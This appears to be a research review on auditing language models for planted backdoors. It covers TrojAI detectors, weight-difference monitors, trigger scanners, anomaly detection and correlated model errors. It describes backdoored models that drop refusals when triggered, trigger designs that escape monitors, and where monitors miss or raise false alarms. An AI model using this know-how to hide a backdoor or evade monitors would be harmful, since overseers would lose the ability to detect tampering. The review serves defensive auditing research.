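*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion weights, instead of training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards. The shared dictionary accounted for 80% of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83% for four separate dictionaries. When each model used the shared dictionary alone, a feature's activity correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as the activity of matched features from separate dictionaries. However, training rewards this agreement, because the dictionary has to rebuild one model's activations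 from another's. The result shows that common features can describe all four models well, but not that each model would yield the same features on its own.

A shared dictionary could still give an auditor a reference population. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) trained dictionaries on panels of four models and tested how well each panel's features predicted the activations of a model left out. The features left 31% to 53% of the variation unexplained for panel members, compared with 59% for Mistral and 73% for Qwen when each was left out. Both are widely used models, so a large unexplained share is not in itself a sign of tampering.

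### Networks with sparse weights

Developers can also train networks whose circuits are easier to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This resembles restricting a programming language so that tools can analyse it more easily.

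For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task when all other activations were fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether a piece of quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

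Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and confirmed that the model failed to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in such networks could be explained one at a time, far more than in a dense model. But sparse networks are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so an auditor is unlikely to receive a leading model in this form. Readable circuits also don't have to recur, since the networks that Chughtai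 and colleagues trained on clock addition were fully readable and still differed.

### Comparison with code idioms

Recurring patterns seem to cover more of a program than of a network, although the measures differ. In Gabel and Su's study, over half of the median C project was made up of 20-token sequences that also appeared elsewhere, once names were replaced. Only a few per cent of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied recurred across networks. Shared dictionaries account for much more of a network's activity, but researchers have to train them, whereas the repetition in code is already in the text.

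Idioms are also easier to recognise than network features. A programmer can identify an idiom by reading it, and Haggis mined idioms from the text of programs without running them. Researchers usually have to run a network on suitable inputs to recognise a feature, and a feature that responds only to a rare trigger may never activate. Induction heads are unusual because a short, general test can identify them. Gurnee and colleagues had to write several hundred automated tests to classify recurring neurons, and Gao and colleagues took about a day to interpret each circuit by hand, even in a sparse network.

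The greatest difference is that code idioms often have a known correct use, such as closing a database cursor, so code that departs from one is worth checking for mistakes. No similar rule requires a language model to contain a particular neuron, and most neurons in a normal GPT-2 model have no close counterpart in the other models.

Induction heads have a standard function, but it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Olsson and colleagues tested models on the opening of a Harry Potter novel, in which "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". Once induction heads had formed, the models were worse at predicting "Potter" than before, because they predicted "Dursley" again.

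Python's grammar defines the correct behaviour for the bracket circuit. Gao and colleagues found the flaw by working out how the circuit counted. Comparing the model's behaviour with that of similar dense models would not have exposed the flaw, because those models made the same mistake.

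## Tests of finding altered models by their irregularities

To measure how often an automatic method finds faults in neural networks, researchers need many models and must know which ones are faulty, so they plant the faults themselves. Most plant backdoors, because ordinary testing doesn't include the trigger and is therefore unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest of these tests was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, a research agency of the United States intelligence services. The test team built 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). The models' tasks included classifying pictures, answering questions, navigating simulated worlds and recognising malicious files. The largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights.

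In a typical image test, the team added a small coloured shape to some of the training pictures and changed their labels, so the network learnt to give a wrong answer whenever the shape appeared. The team published some of the models, said which had backdoors, and kept the rest on its own computers. Competing research groups submitted detectors that estimated the probability that each hidden model had a backdoor. The published models served as the reference population, which ranged from about a dozen to more than 1,600.

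TrojAI's main measure of success became the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which depends on the score at which an auditor raises the alarm. It also doesn't depend on the share of models that have backdoors, which was about half in TrojAI and is presumably far lower among models people download. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and a detector caught 90% of backdoors and flagged 5% of clean models, about 98% of the models it flagged would be clean.

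The competitors mainly used two approaches. One was to look for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights. The other, trigger inversion, was to search for the trigger by repeatedly adjusting an input until the model changed its answer. If one small patch makes a network classify almost any picture as a stop sign, that patch may be a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful approach, especially for larger models, but it takes much more computing.

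One test of the weights compares a network's classes with each other, so it needs no other models. A backdoor that sends every triggered picture to the same class forces the network's last layer to assign a very wide range of features to that class. In networks whose last hidden layer uses ReLU, this tends to give the class unusually large positive weights. The test adds up the last layer's weights for each class and checks whether one total stands out. But Reese and colleagues note that the totals also vary naturally between architectures and data sets, so a collection of clean and altered networks still helps in deciding how large a difference is suspicious.

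### A linear classifier on weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* that, in one set of TrojAI image classifiers, the average size of the weights distinguished networks with backdoors from clean ones no better than guessing. Larger weights might be expected in a network with a backdoor, because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of the weights in each layer separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some evidence of the backdoors.

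Huster and colleagues then built a detector from individual weights:

1. Subtract the weights of the public model from which the networks were fine-tuned, and put each layer on a common scale.
2. Find the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean and altered networks when used alone.
3. Within those blocks, find the 1,000 single weights that best separate them.
4. Fit a formula that turns those 1,000 values into a probability.

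The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + b))

where each x is the value of one chosen weight, and the fitting procedure sets the coefficients c and the constant b. The table compares its AUC with that of the best competing detector in six TrojAI rounds.

| Task | Published models | Linear classifier | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (round 10) | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
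| Image recognition (round 11) | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection (round 13) | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Simulated navigation (round 14) | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering (round 15) | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Simulated navigation (round 16) | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the hidden models differed from the published ones and had different triggers, and the linear classifier did little better than guessing. The only detectors to exceed 0.8 used trigger inversion, which doesn't require the hidden models' weights to resemble those of the published models.

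The classifier also looks up weights by their position, so each architecture needs its own classifier. Huster and colleagues found that fitting one generally took about 50 example models. In a round with nine combinations of task and architecture, they had only about 23 examples for each, and many of the classifiers did poorly. Adding models from the test set raised the average AUC to 0.77. An auditor who receives a new kind of language model is unlikely to have 50 others like it, half of them with known backdoors.

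Networks trained from scratch can have their units in any order, so for these networks Huster and colleagues sorted the weights in each block from lowest to highest. For example, if a block contains 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in one network and 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 in another, both become −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The classifier then compares the distribution of the weights instead of their original positions.

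They tested this on networks from a separate competition, 250 for each of four image tasks, half of them with backdoors. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. It made detection worse for the fine-tuned networks of round 11, lowering the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 in one architecture, because it discarded positions that were already comparable.

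Sorting also helped with triggers the classifiers had not been fitted to. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks to recognise pictures of clothing, using two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. Classifiers fitted to networks with one trigger and tested on networks with the other had AUCs between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. The distribution of a layer's weights is a poor guide to what a network does, but it can evidently be enough to detect a backdoor if the comparison networks are alike in almost every other way.

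Other TrojAI detectors also depended on such close comparisons. When the test team ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, many that had done well in their own round did poorly. Reese and colleagues add that weight analysis becomes much less effective in large models, where the signs of a backdoor are statistically insignificant.

### Unusual directions in weight changes

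An auditor who has the original of a fine-tuned model doesn't need a collection of other models. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the difference between the two versions of a weight matrix,

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original

Fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, so it changes the matrix's output for input activations a by ΔW·a. Zhong and Raghunathan compute the singular vectors of ΔW with the largest singular values, which are the directions that fine-tuning changed most. They take 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers.

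Their monitor then measures how closely the activations line up with each direction while the model processes ordinary chats, and records the highest and lowest values for each direction. It flags any later chat that falls outside the range for at least one direction, and widens that range to include it. The monitor therefore compares each new chat with the model's own earlier chats.

This rule limits the rate of false alarms. If the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary chats, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 chats. The actual rate can be much lower, because an unusual chat often sets records in several directions at once.

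Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on language models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The table gives the share of triggered chats that the monitor flagged by the end of the model's reply, and the share of ordinary chats that it flagged by mistake.

| How the backdoor was planted | Triggered chats flagged | Ordinary chats flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
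| Adapter, several triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, two types of trigger | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning, several triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Falsified human feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 66.7% figure to the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were among that model's triggers and also common in the ordinary chats, so the monitor had already recorded their effects as normal. The monitor did much better with different trigger words.

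These false-alarm rates are low, but a service that handles a million chats a day would still get 2,000 to 7,000 false alarms daily. The experiment measured triggered and ordinary chats separately, so it has no realistic base rate of triggered chats. The monitor also can't find a backdoor before somebody uses the trigger.

The results were less consistent for models that developers had trained to "forget" a subject. The monitor flagged 91% of chats about Harry Potter in one such model (with a 1.8% false-alarm rate), but only 36% of chats about dangerous biology and computer security in another (with a 0.7% false-alarm rate). Detection was also less reliable without the original model. When Zhong and Raghunathan took directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others.

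They then looked for unusual directions in three widely used models that nobody was known to have tampered with. They ran a million chats through each model and had another AI model summarise the chats that scored highest and lowest in each direction. Emoji came up in 2.3% of the summaries for Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.1% for OLMo and 0.2% for Llama 3.1. Qwen did use emoji more often. In 50 replies where emoji would have been appropriate, it used them half the time, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. The method had found a real but harmless result of fine-tuning.

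A subject can also be common in the fine-tuning data without producing a direction of its own. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the samples taken from OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of the summaries mentioned politics. An auditor who finds no direction for a subject therefore can't conclude that the model wasn't trained on it.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Activations can also reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when it is processing unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on one narrow subject. Twenty had learnt false facts, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Six had learnt to give harmful advice, six to play a game in which they kept a word secret, and one to express a love of cats.

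Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts. They then found the words that this average difference most strongly promoted, which for the cake model included "culinary". They also added a multiple of the average difference to the activations while the model was writing. When they did this to the model fine-tuned to express a love of cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer was about coffee for cats.

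They gave these results to an AI agent and let it ask both models five questions. The agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it in only 39%, even with 50 questions. Specific details were harder to identify. The agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, and the agent without them did so for 1%.

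All 33 models had been altered, so the test could not measure false alarms. The agent also knew it was looking for the purpose of some fine-tuning. The 91% is therefore how often it could describe an alteration it knew existed, and it might also have described an imaginary one in an unaltered model.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by assigning a higher probability to words about cakes in every context. Minder and colleagues tested this by taking the fine-tuned model's activations and replacing their component along the average difference with the original model's. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text.

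Mixing other material into the fine-tuning data removed most of the traces. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened them considerably. With equal numbers of web and fine-tuning texts, the agent's average score never rose above 2 out of 5, although some models also learnt the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a general chatbot.

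### Scanning language models for triggers

Several papers from 2026 describe scanners that look for a backdoor's trigger before anyone uses it. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses only the weights, without running the suspect model or comparing it with other altered models. It ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to be part of a trigger. The researchers finalized the method before testing it on new kinds of trigger in two small language models. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

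This test compares each token with the rest of the vocabulary. Some token ranks first even in a clean model, so an auditor also needs to know how high the top score normally is. The 14 successes all come from models with backdoors, so they can't provide a false-alarm rate.

*TokenScanner* (2026) also checks the whole vocabulary, but for adapters that change what an image generator draws. Many of the highest-ranked tokens were only close to the trigger in meaning or spelling, but most of these could also set off the backdoor, so a scanner may not have to find the exact trigger. For each type of attack where this was possible, the researchers also tested 120 clean adapters trained with the same settings as the altered ones. Without this control, a scanner could appear to detect backdoors when it was only detecting differences in training settings.

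Another scanner, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, lets the suspect model generate text freely and relies on it to reproduce memorised parts of a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about a fictional series. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor. Many different sentences could trigger it, so the model may have had no single phrase to memorise. The method could still work for triggers that are fixed phrases.

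Any of these methods may fail against someone who designs a backdoor to evade it.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags inputs that a model processes in an unusual way, even if its answers look normal. An auditor runs the model on inputs that seem trustworthy and records its activations. A detector then scores each new input by how far its activations differ from the recorded ones. If one unit's activation averages 2 on trusted inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then an activation of 4 is four standard deviations above the average and therefore suspicious. Practical detectors combine many such measurements. The trusted inputs are the reference population, so the auditor needs neither other models nor an earlier version of this one.

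Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of measurement and scoring rule on models with planted quirks. Some detectors separated normal and anomalous inputs well on some tasks, but none did so on all models and tasks. They think the technique may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and better ways of evaluating them. Because the results varied so much, an auditor can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured on one task will hold for another.

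Zhong and Raghunathan also found that a simple activation measure gave inconsistent results. It flagged prompts on which the activations of the fine-tuned and original models differed most in size. They set it to allow 2% false alarms and tested it on five models that had acquired backdoors in the same way. It caught 97%, 96%, 52%, 20% and 12% of triggered prompts in the five models.

Some activation methods need many anomalous examples to work. Zhong and Raghunathan used a standard technique to find the directions in which a set of activations varies most. These directions separated triggered prompts from the others when the set contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained ten. They also cite an experiment in which sparse autoencoders were used to identify texts about a given concept. The F1 score, which combines the share of target texts found with the share of flagged texts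 that are correct, fell from 0.70 when half the texts were about the concept to 0.24 when 1% were. Part of that drop comes from the lower base rate alone.

These methods also assume that planted behaviour looks abnormal inside the model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined this in a family of language models that switch languages when given a trigger. They compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, the overlap was equivalent to three to six shared heads. They conclude that the trigger mostly takes over parts the model already uses for language instead of forming a new circuit. If so, an auditor looking for an unfamiliar circuit would not find one.

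*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model from the same family and found something that does look unusual. The trigger, nine tokens of Latin, made the model continue English text in French. Through most of the middle layers, the trigger's signal travelled in directions separate from those that normally represent the language of the text, and a test for language still classified the text as English. The two findings are compatible because the same attention heads can carry signals in different directions. An auditor would have to look in the right directions, since a check for signs of French in the middle layers would miss the trigger.

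Detecting such a signal doesn't necessarily explain the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with similar triggers and found features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But turning off the features in attention and feedforward layers rarely stopped the triggered change of language. Turning off features in the main stream of activations that runs between layers could stop it. The researchers knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor can't do.

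### Planted and naturally arising flaws

Researchers who plant flaws know which models have been altered, so they can count both misses and false alarms. But they usually choose flaws that work reliably. For one TrojAI round on language models, the test team accepted a model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four detectors had perfect AUCs on that round's test models. When the team tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly at the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

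Ordinary training can produce something similar to a backdoor without anyone planting it. If most training pictures of cows show grass, a network may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans and found that detectors sometimes confuse them with planted ones. These detections are false alarms for an auditor looking for tampering, though they still reveal real problems with the model's reliability.

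The test team looked for natural flaws in clean models that at least half of the competing groups' best detectors had misclassified. These made up 126 of the 1,730 clean models in the first 12 rounds, or about 7%. They tended to have had more training to resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. In one round, half of the 36 misclassified models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections used in that round. The team couldn't tell whether those reviews had caused real flaws or whether the detectors worked badly on models trained on them. Some of the misclassified models may have been unusual without being faulty, as code can be.

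The team also found natural flaws without comparing models. It grouped test pictures by properties such as cloud cover, location and time of day, and checked whether a network's errors differed between groups. One network's accuracy in recognising military facilities was markedly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. This method can find a flaw that every available model shares, but only if somebody thinks of the relevant property.

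A planted flaw is also usually the last thing a model learns, so an auditor may have a version from just before it appeared. Flaws from ordinary training develop alongside the model's useful abilities, so there may be no earlier version that has the abilities without the flaws. If a flaw comes from data that many developers use, the comparison models will probably have it too, just as the dense models that Gao and colleagues tested made the same bracket mistake.

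A detector's failure to find a planted flaw is more informative than its success. A detector that misses a strong, isolated alteration is unlikely to find a weaker one spread throughout training, but one that finds the strong alteration may still miss the weaker one. To make the tests more realistic, Minder and colleagues recommend training altered models on as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

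## Whether the explanation applies to trained weights: the arguments

Rice's theorem, which rules out any algorithm that decides what every program does, also comes up in arguments about whether anyone can check an AI system. The usual reply is that nobody needs to check every program. This is convincing for code partly because people write programs in conventional ways, and whether it is convincing for trained networks depends on whether training produces anything as orderly.

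### Rice's theorem and particular programs

The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argues that no AI can reliably tell from an arbitrary second AI's source code whether that second AI has a given property. *Design, Implement and Verify* quotes another forum argument that no procedure can decide whether an AI is friendly.

*Design, Implement and Verify* replies that this argument proves too much, because it also rules out a general test for whether a program adds two numbers. A program could run some other program *J* for *a* steps, then return *a* + *b* − 1 if *J* has finished and *a* + *b* if it hasn't. It adds correctly for every input only if *J* never finishes. But somebody making a calculator doesn't have to classify such programs, because they only need to write one program that clearly adds, which is easy.

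CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, takes a similar view in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. Although no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. It takes much less effort to write one that is unpredictable in practice, such as the two-line program about cubes whose outcome nobody knew until 2019.

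Both replies are about programs that people write. The maker of a calculator can choose a form that is easy to check, but a developer who trains a network chooses the architecture and the data, not the individual weights. An auditor could still reject every network that a checker can't verify, but this would be useful only if some good networks passed. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that nobody can formally certify an AI system's alignment over unlimited inputs. That argument does not settle how hard it is to check a particular trained network for a narrower fault.

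### The missing reader

Programmers use recognisable names and familiar forms partly because other people have to read their code. Training, which has no such readers, adjusts weights to improve the network's outputs. That goal does not favour readable weights over unreadable ones that produce the same outputs, and it does not require the same job to be done in the same way each time.

The results can be unfamiliar even in tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (2026) describes a collection of them from the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical explanations of how networks behave. The largest one that the center's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They also studied a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and correctly reports the position of the second-largest 95.3% of the time.

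They worked out what a few of its 16 hidden units do. One, for example, approximately stores the largest number seen before the most recent one. They used these findings to design a network by hand, with 22 hidden units, that is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in their own design. Although a programmer could write a program for this task in a few lines, the human design explained little of the trained network.

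Under the center's strict standard, understanding a network means being able to estimate its accuracy from the weights at least as efficiently as by running it on random inputs. An auditor looking for one kind of fault might need much less understanding.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, though they call the principle behind this optimism a conjecture. Induction heads support this view because researchers can explain step by step how these circuits work, and the circuits recur across language models.

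Another reply is that people don't have to be able to understand the explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large as the network and as hard for a person to follow, because an algorithm will use it. Bug finders also work without understanding programs as people do, but those that Engler and colleagues built relied on function names, and a checker for weights would need a substitute for those names.

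### When most models share a flaw

Common practice in Linux was evidence of correct practice because many programmers wrote the code, and most made their choices separately. But a single training process sets all of a network's weights. Different developers also use similar architectures and much of the same data, so a hundred networks may provide far less independent evidence than a hundred programmers.

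Suppose an auditor compares 100 similar models, and 95 of them have learnt the same false rule from the same data. The score that Engler and colleagues used, with the expected share of obedient cases set to 0.9, is

z = (0.95 − 0.9) / √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.05 / 0.03 ≈ 1.7

The ranking treats the flaw as the rule and flags the five sound models as exceptions. Adding more models of the same kind raises the score for this mistaken rule, to about 5.3 when 950 out of 1,000 models have the flaw. If all the models have the flaw, the ranking flags nothing.

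Copied errors cause the same problem in code, and Li and Zhou handled it by counting each group of copies as one case. If all 95 flawed models were fine-tuned from one public model and the five sound ones were trained separately, the auditor would have six cases, only one of them flawed. The majority would then be right, although six cases are too few for a high score. This method requires knowing where the models came from, and it fails if separately trained models learnt the flaw from the same data.

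A report that flags the wrong models can still be useful. The warning about `seg_alloc` concerned a correct caller but led the researchers to a faulty one. An auditor who asked why five models differed from the rest might likewise find that the five were right. That would be harder to find out with weights than with code, because the auditor can't simply read the two versions and compare them.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

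Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how independent language models are by comparing their wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

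Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If two models independently chose among three wrong answers with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they would agree 54% of the time. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions.

Tempting wrong answers don't easily explain why some pairs of models agree so much more than others. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed more, as did models on Hugging Face with the same architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

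More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that also uses the probability a model gives to each answer. If the trend has continued, today's leading models are even less independent than those in these studies.

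Later research found high agreement on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions some model had the correct answer but the majority vote was wrong.

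*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, much higher than the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found in earlier research on human forecasters, although the people answered different questions.

These studies examine answers, and two models could reach the same wrong answer by different internal routes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, therefore looked at activations as well. They gave 15 models from five families true and false claims, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from each model's activations whether a claim was true. They then measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. This rate is

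p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 8.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers it only to 7.2%, but halving each model's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to 3.7%.

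Gorbett and colleagues compared two models' written answers with probes that accepted the same share of claims. In their written answers, both models accepted the same false claim in 13.3% of cases. For the probes, the figure was 9.1%. The improvement came almost entirely from the probes' greater accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated between the models as the answers' errors (0.28 versus 0.25), so looking inside the models did not make the errors more independent.

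Choosing models from different families didn't help much either. With one type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Correlated errors are also some evidence that models share internal patterns, and therefore that trained networks are regular. But they make it less plausible that a departure from the usual pattern is a fault.

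### Contradictions inside one model

A contradiction between MUST beliefs reveals an error in code, regardless of what most programmers do. An auditor could likewise look for contradictions within a single model, even if every other model had the same flaw.

Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, and the auditor doesn't need to know which. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, so the fraction of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for how often they share errors.

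Many shared errors involve no contradiction. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check reveals those six errors. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent but wrong. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the data set. The check would find no errors in a model that always answered consistently, no matter how many of its answers were wrong.

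The method also requires an auditor to write suitable pairs of claims, which is difficult when a backdoor's trigger is unknown. Contradictions between parts of the weights would be closer to what Engler and colleagues looked for in code. An auditor would first have to work out which assumptions each part depends on to find such a contradiction.

### Whether training favours simple solutions

Training may produce orderly weights even if nobody reads them. A network has too few weights to store every fact separately, so it benefits from rules that cover many cases. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), an essay about the Alignment Research Center's plans, gives the example of a model that could learn something more general about falling instead of memorising separately that apples fall and that pears fall.

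The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on addition with remainders fit this idea. A large enough network could memorise the answers for all 12,769 input pairs, but the trained networks used rotations. If a task has only a few simple solutions, networks trained separately may find the same ones.

However, much of what a language model learns, such as that "Obama" follows "Barack", cannot be reduced to a general rule. One commenter in the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle* argues that a language model predicts text well mainly because it has stored a vast amount of such knowledge. On this view, most of the weights would hold details that the model needs but that follow no general pattern.

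Simple solutions can also be wrong. The bracket-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues studied failed on long lists because it used a simple average. One commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* accepts that training roughly favours simplicity but doubts that this rules out scheming, in which a model behaves well only to serve a hidden aim. A preference for simplicity would give an auditor patterns to look for, but it would not make faults stand out from them.

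### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits. Here a circuit is an arrangement of logic gates that turns one string of bits into another, not a part of a neural network.

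The conjecture concerns reversible circuits with 3n-bit inputs and outputs, in which every output comes from exactly one input. A circuit C has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

This would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved randomly. If n is 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is roughly e^−1024, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

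The conjecture is that a checking procedure V exists that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size), and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

The advice acts as an explanation by describing structure that could give the circuit its property. It doesn't have to be a proof, and V may accept some circuits that lack the property.

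The center cares about this because a trained network is also surprising, in that it predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would. By the same reasoning, something in its structure should explain why. But the formal conjecture covers only one property of reversible circuits. Even if it is true, trained networks might not have short explanations, or nobody might be able to find them.

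The conjecture is unproved, and the center acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. If the second condition covered all circuits without the property instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that whenever no input makes a circuit do a certain thing, there is a short, easily checked proof of this. The center's researchers don't believe that NP = coNP, but they consider the 99% version much weaker, because V only has to detect that a circuit doesn't look random. In their experiments, small circuits with the property had obvious structure, but they don't know whether large ones do.

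Some critics in the online discussion argue that certain mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking every case. One cites Gödel's result that some short statements have only enormously long proofs. The researchers reply that an explanation can be convincing without being a proof, and that they don't expect one for every coincidence. Descriptions of 10 bits can pick out 1,024 different cases, so something that happens in 1% of cases will happen in about ten of these by chance. The property P(C), however, is so improbable that chance shouldn't produce even one example. The critic who cited Gödel answers that any system of informal arguments would have gaps too, as systems of proof do.

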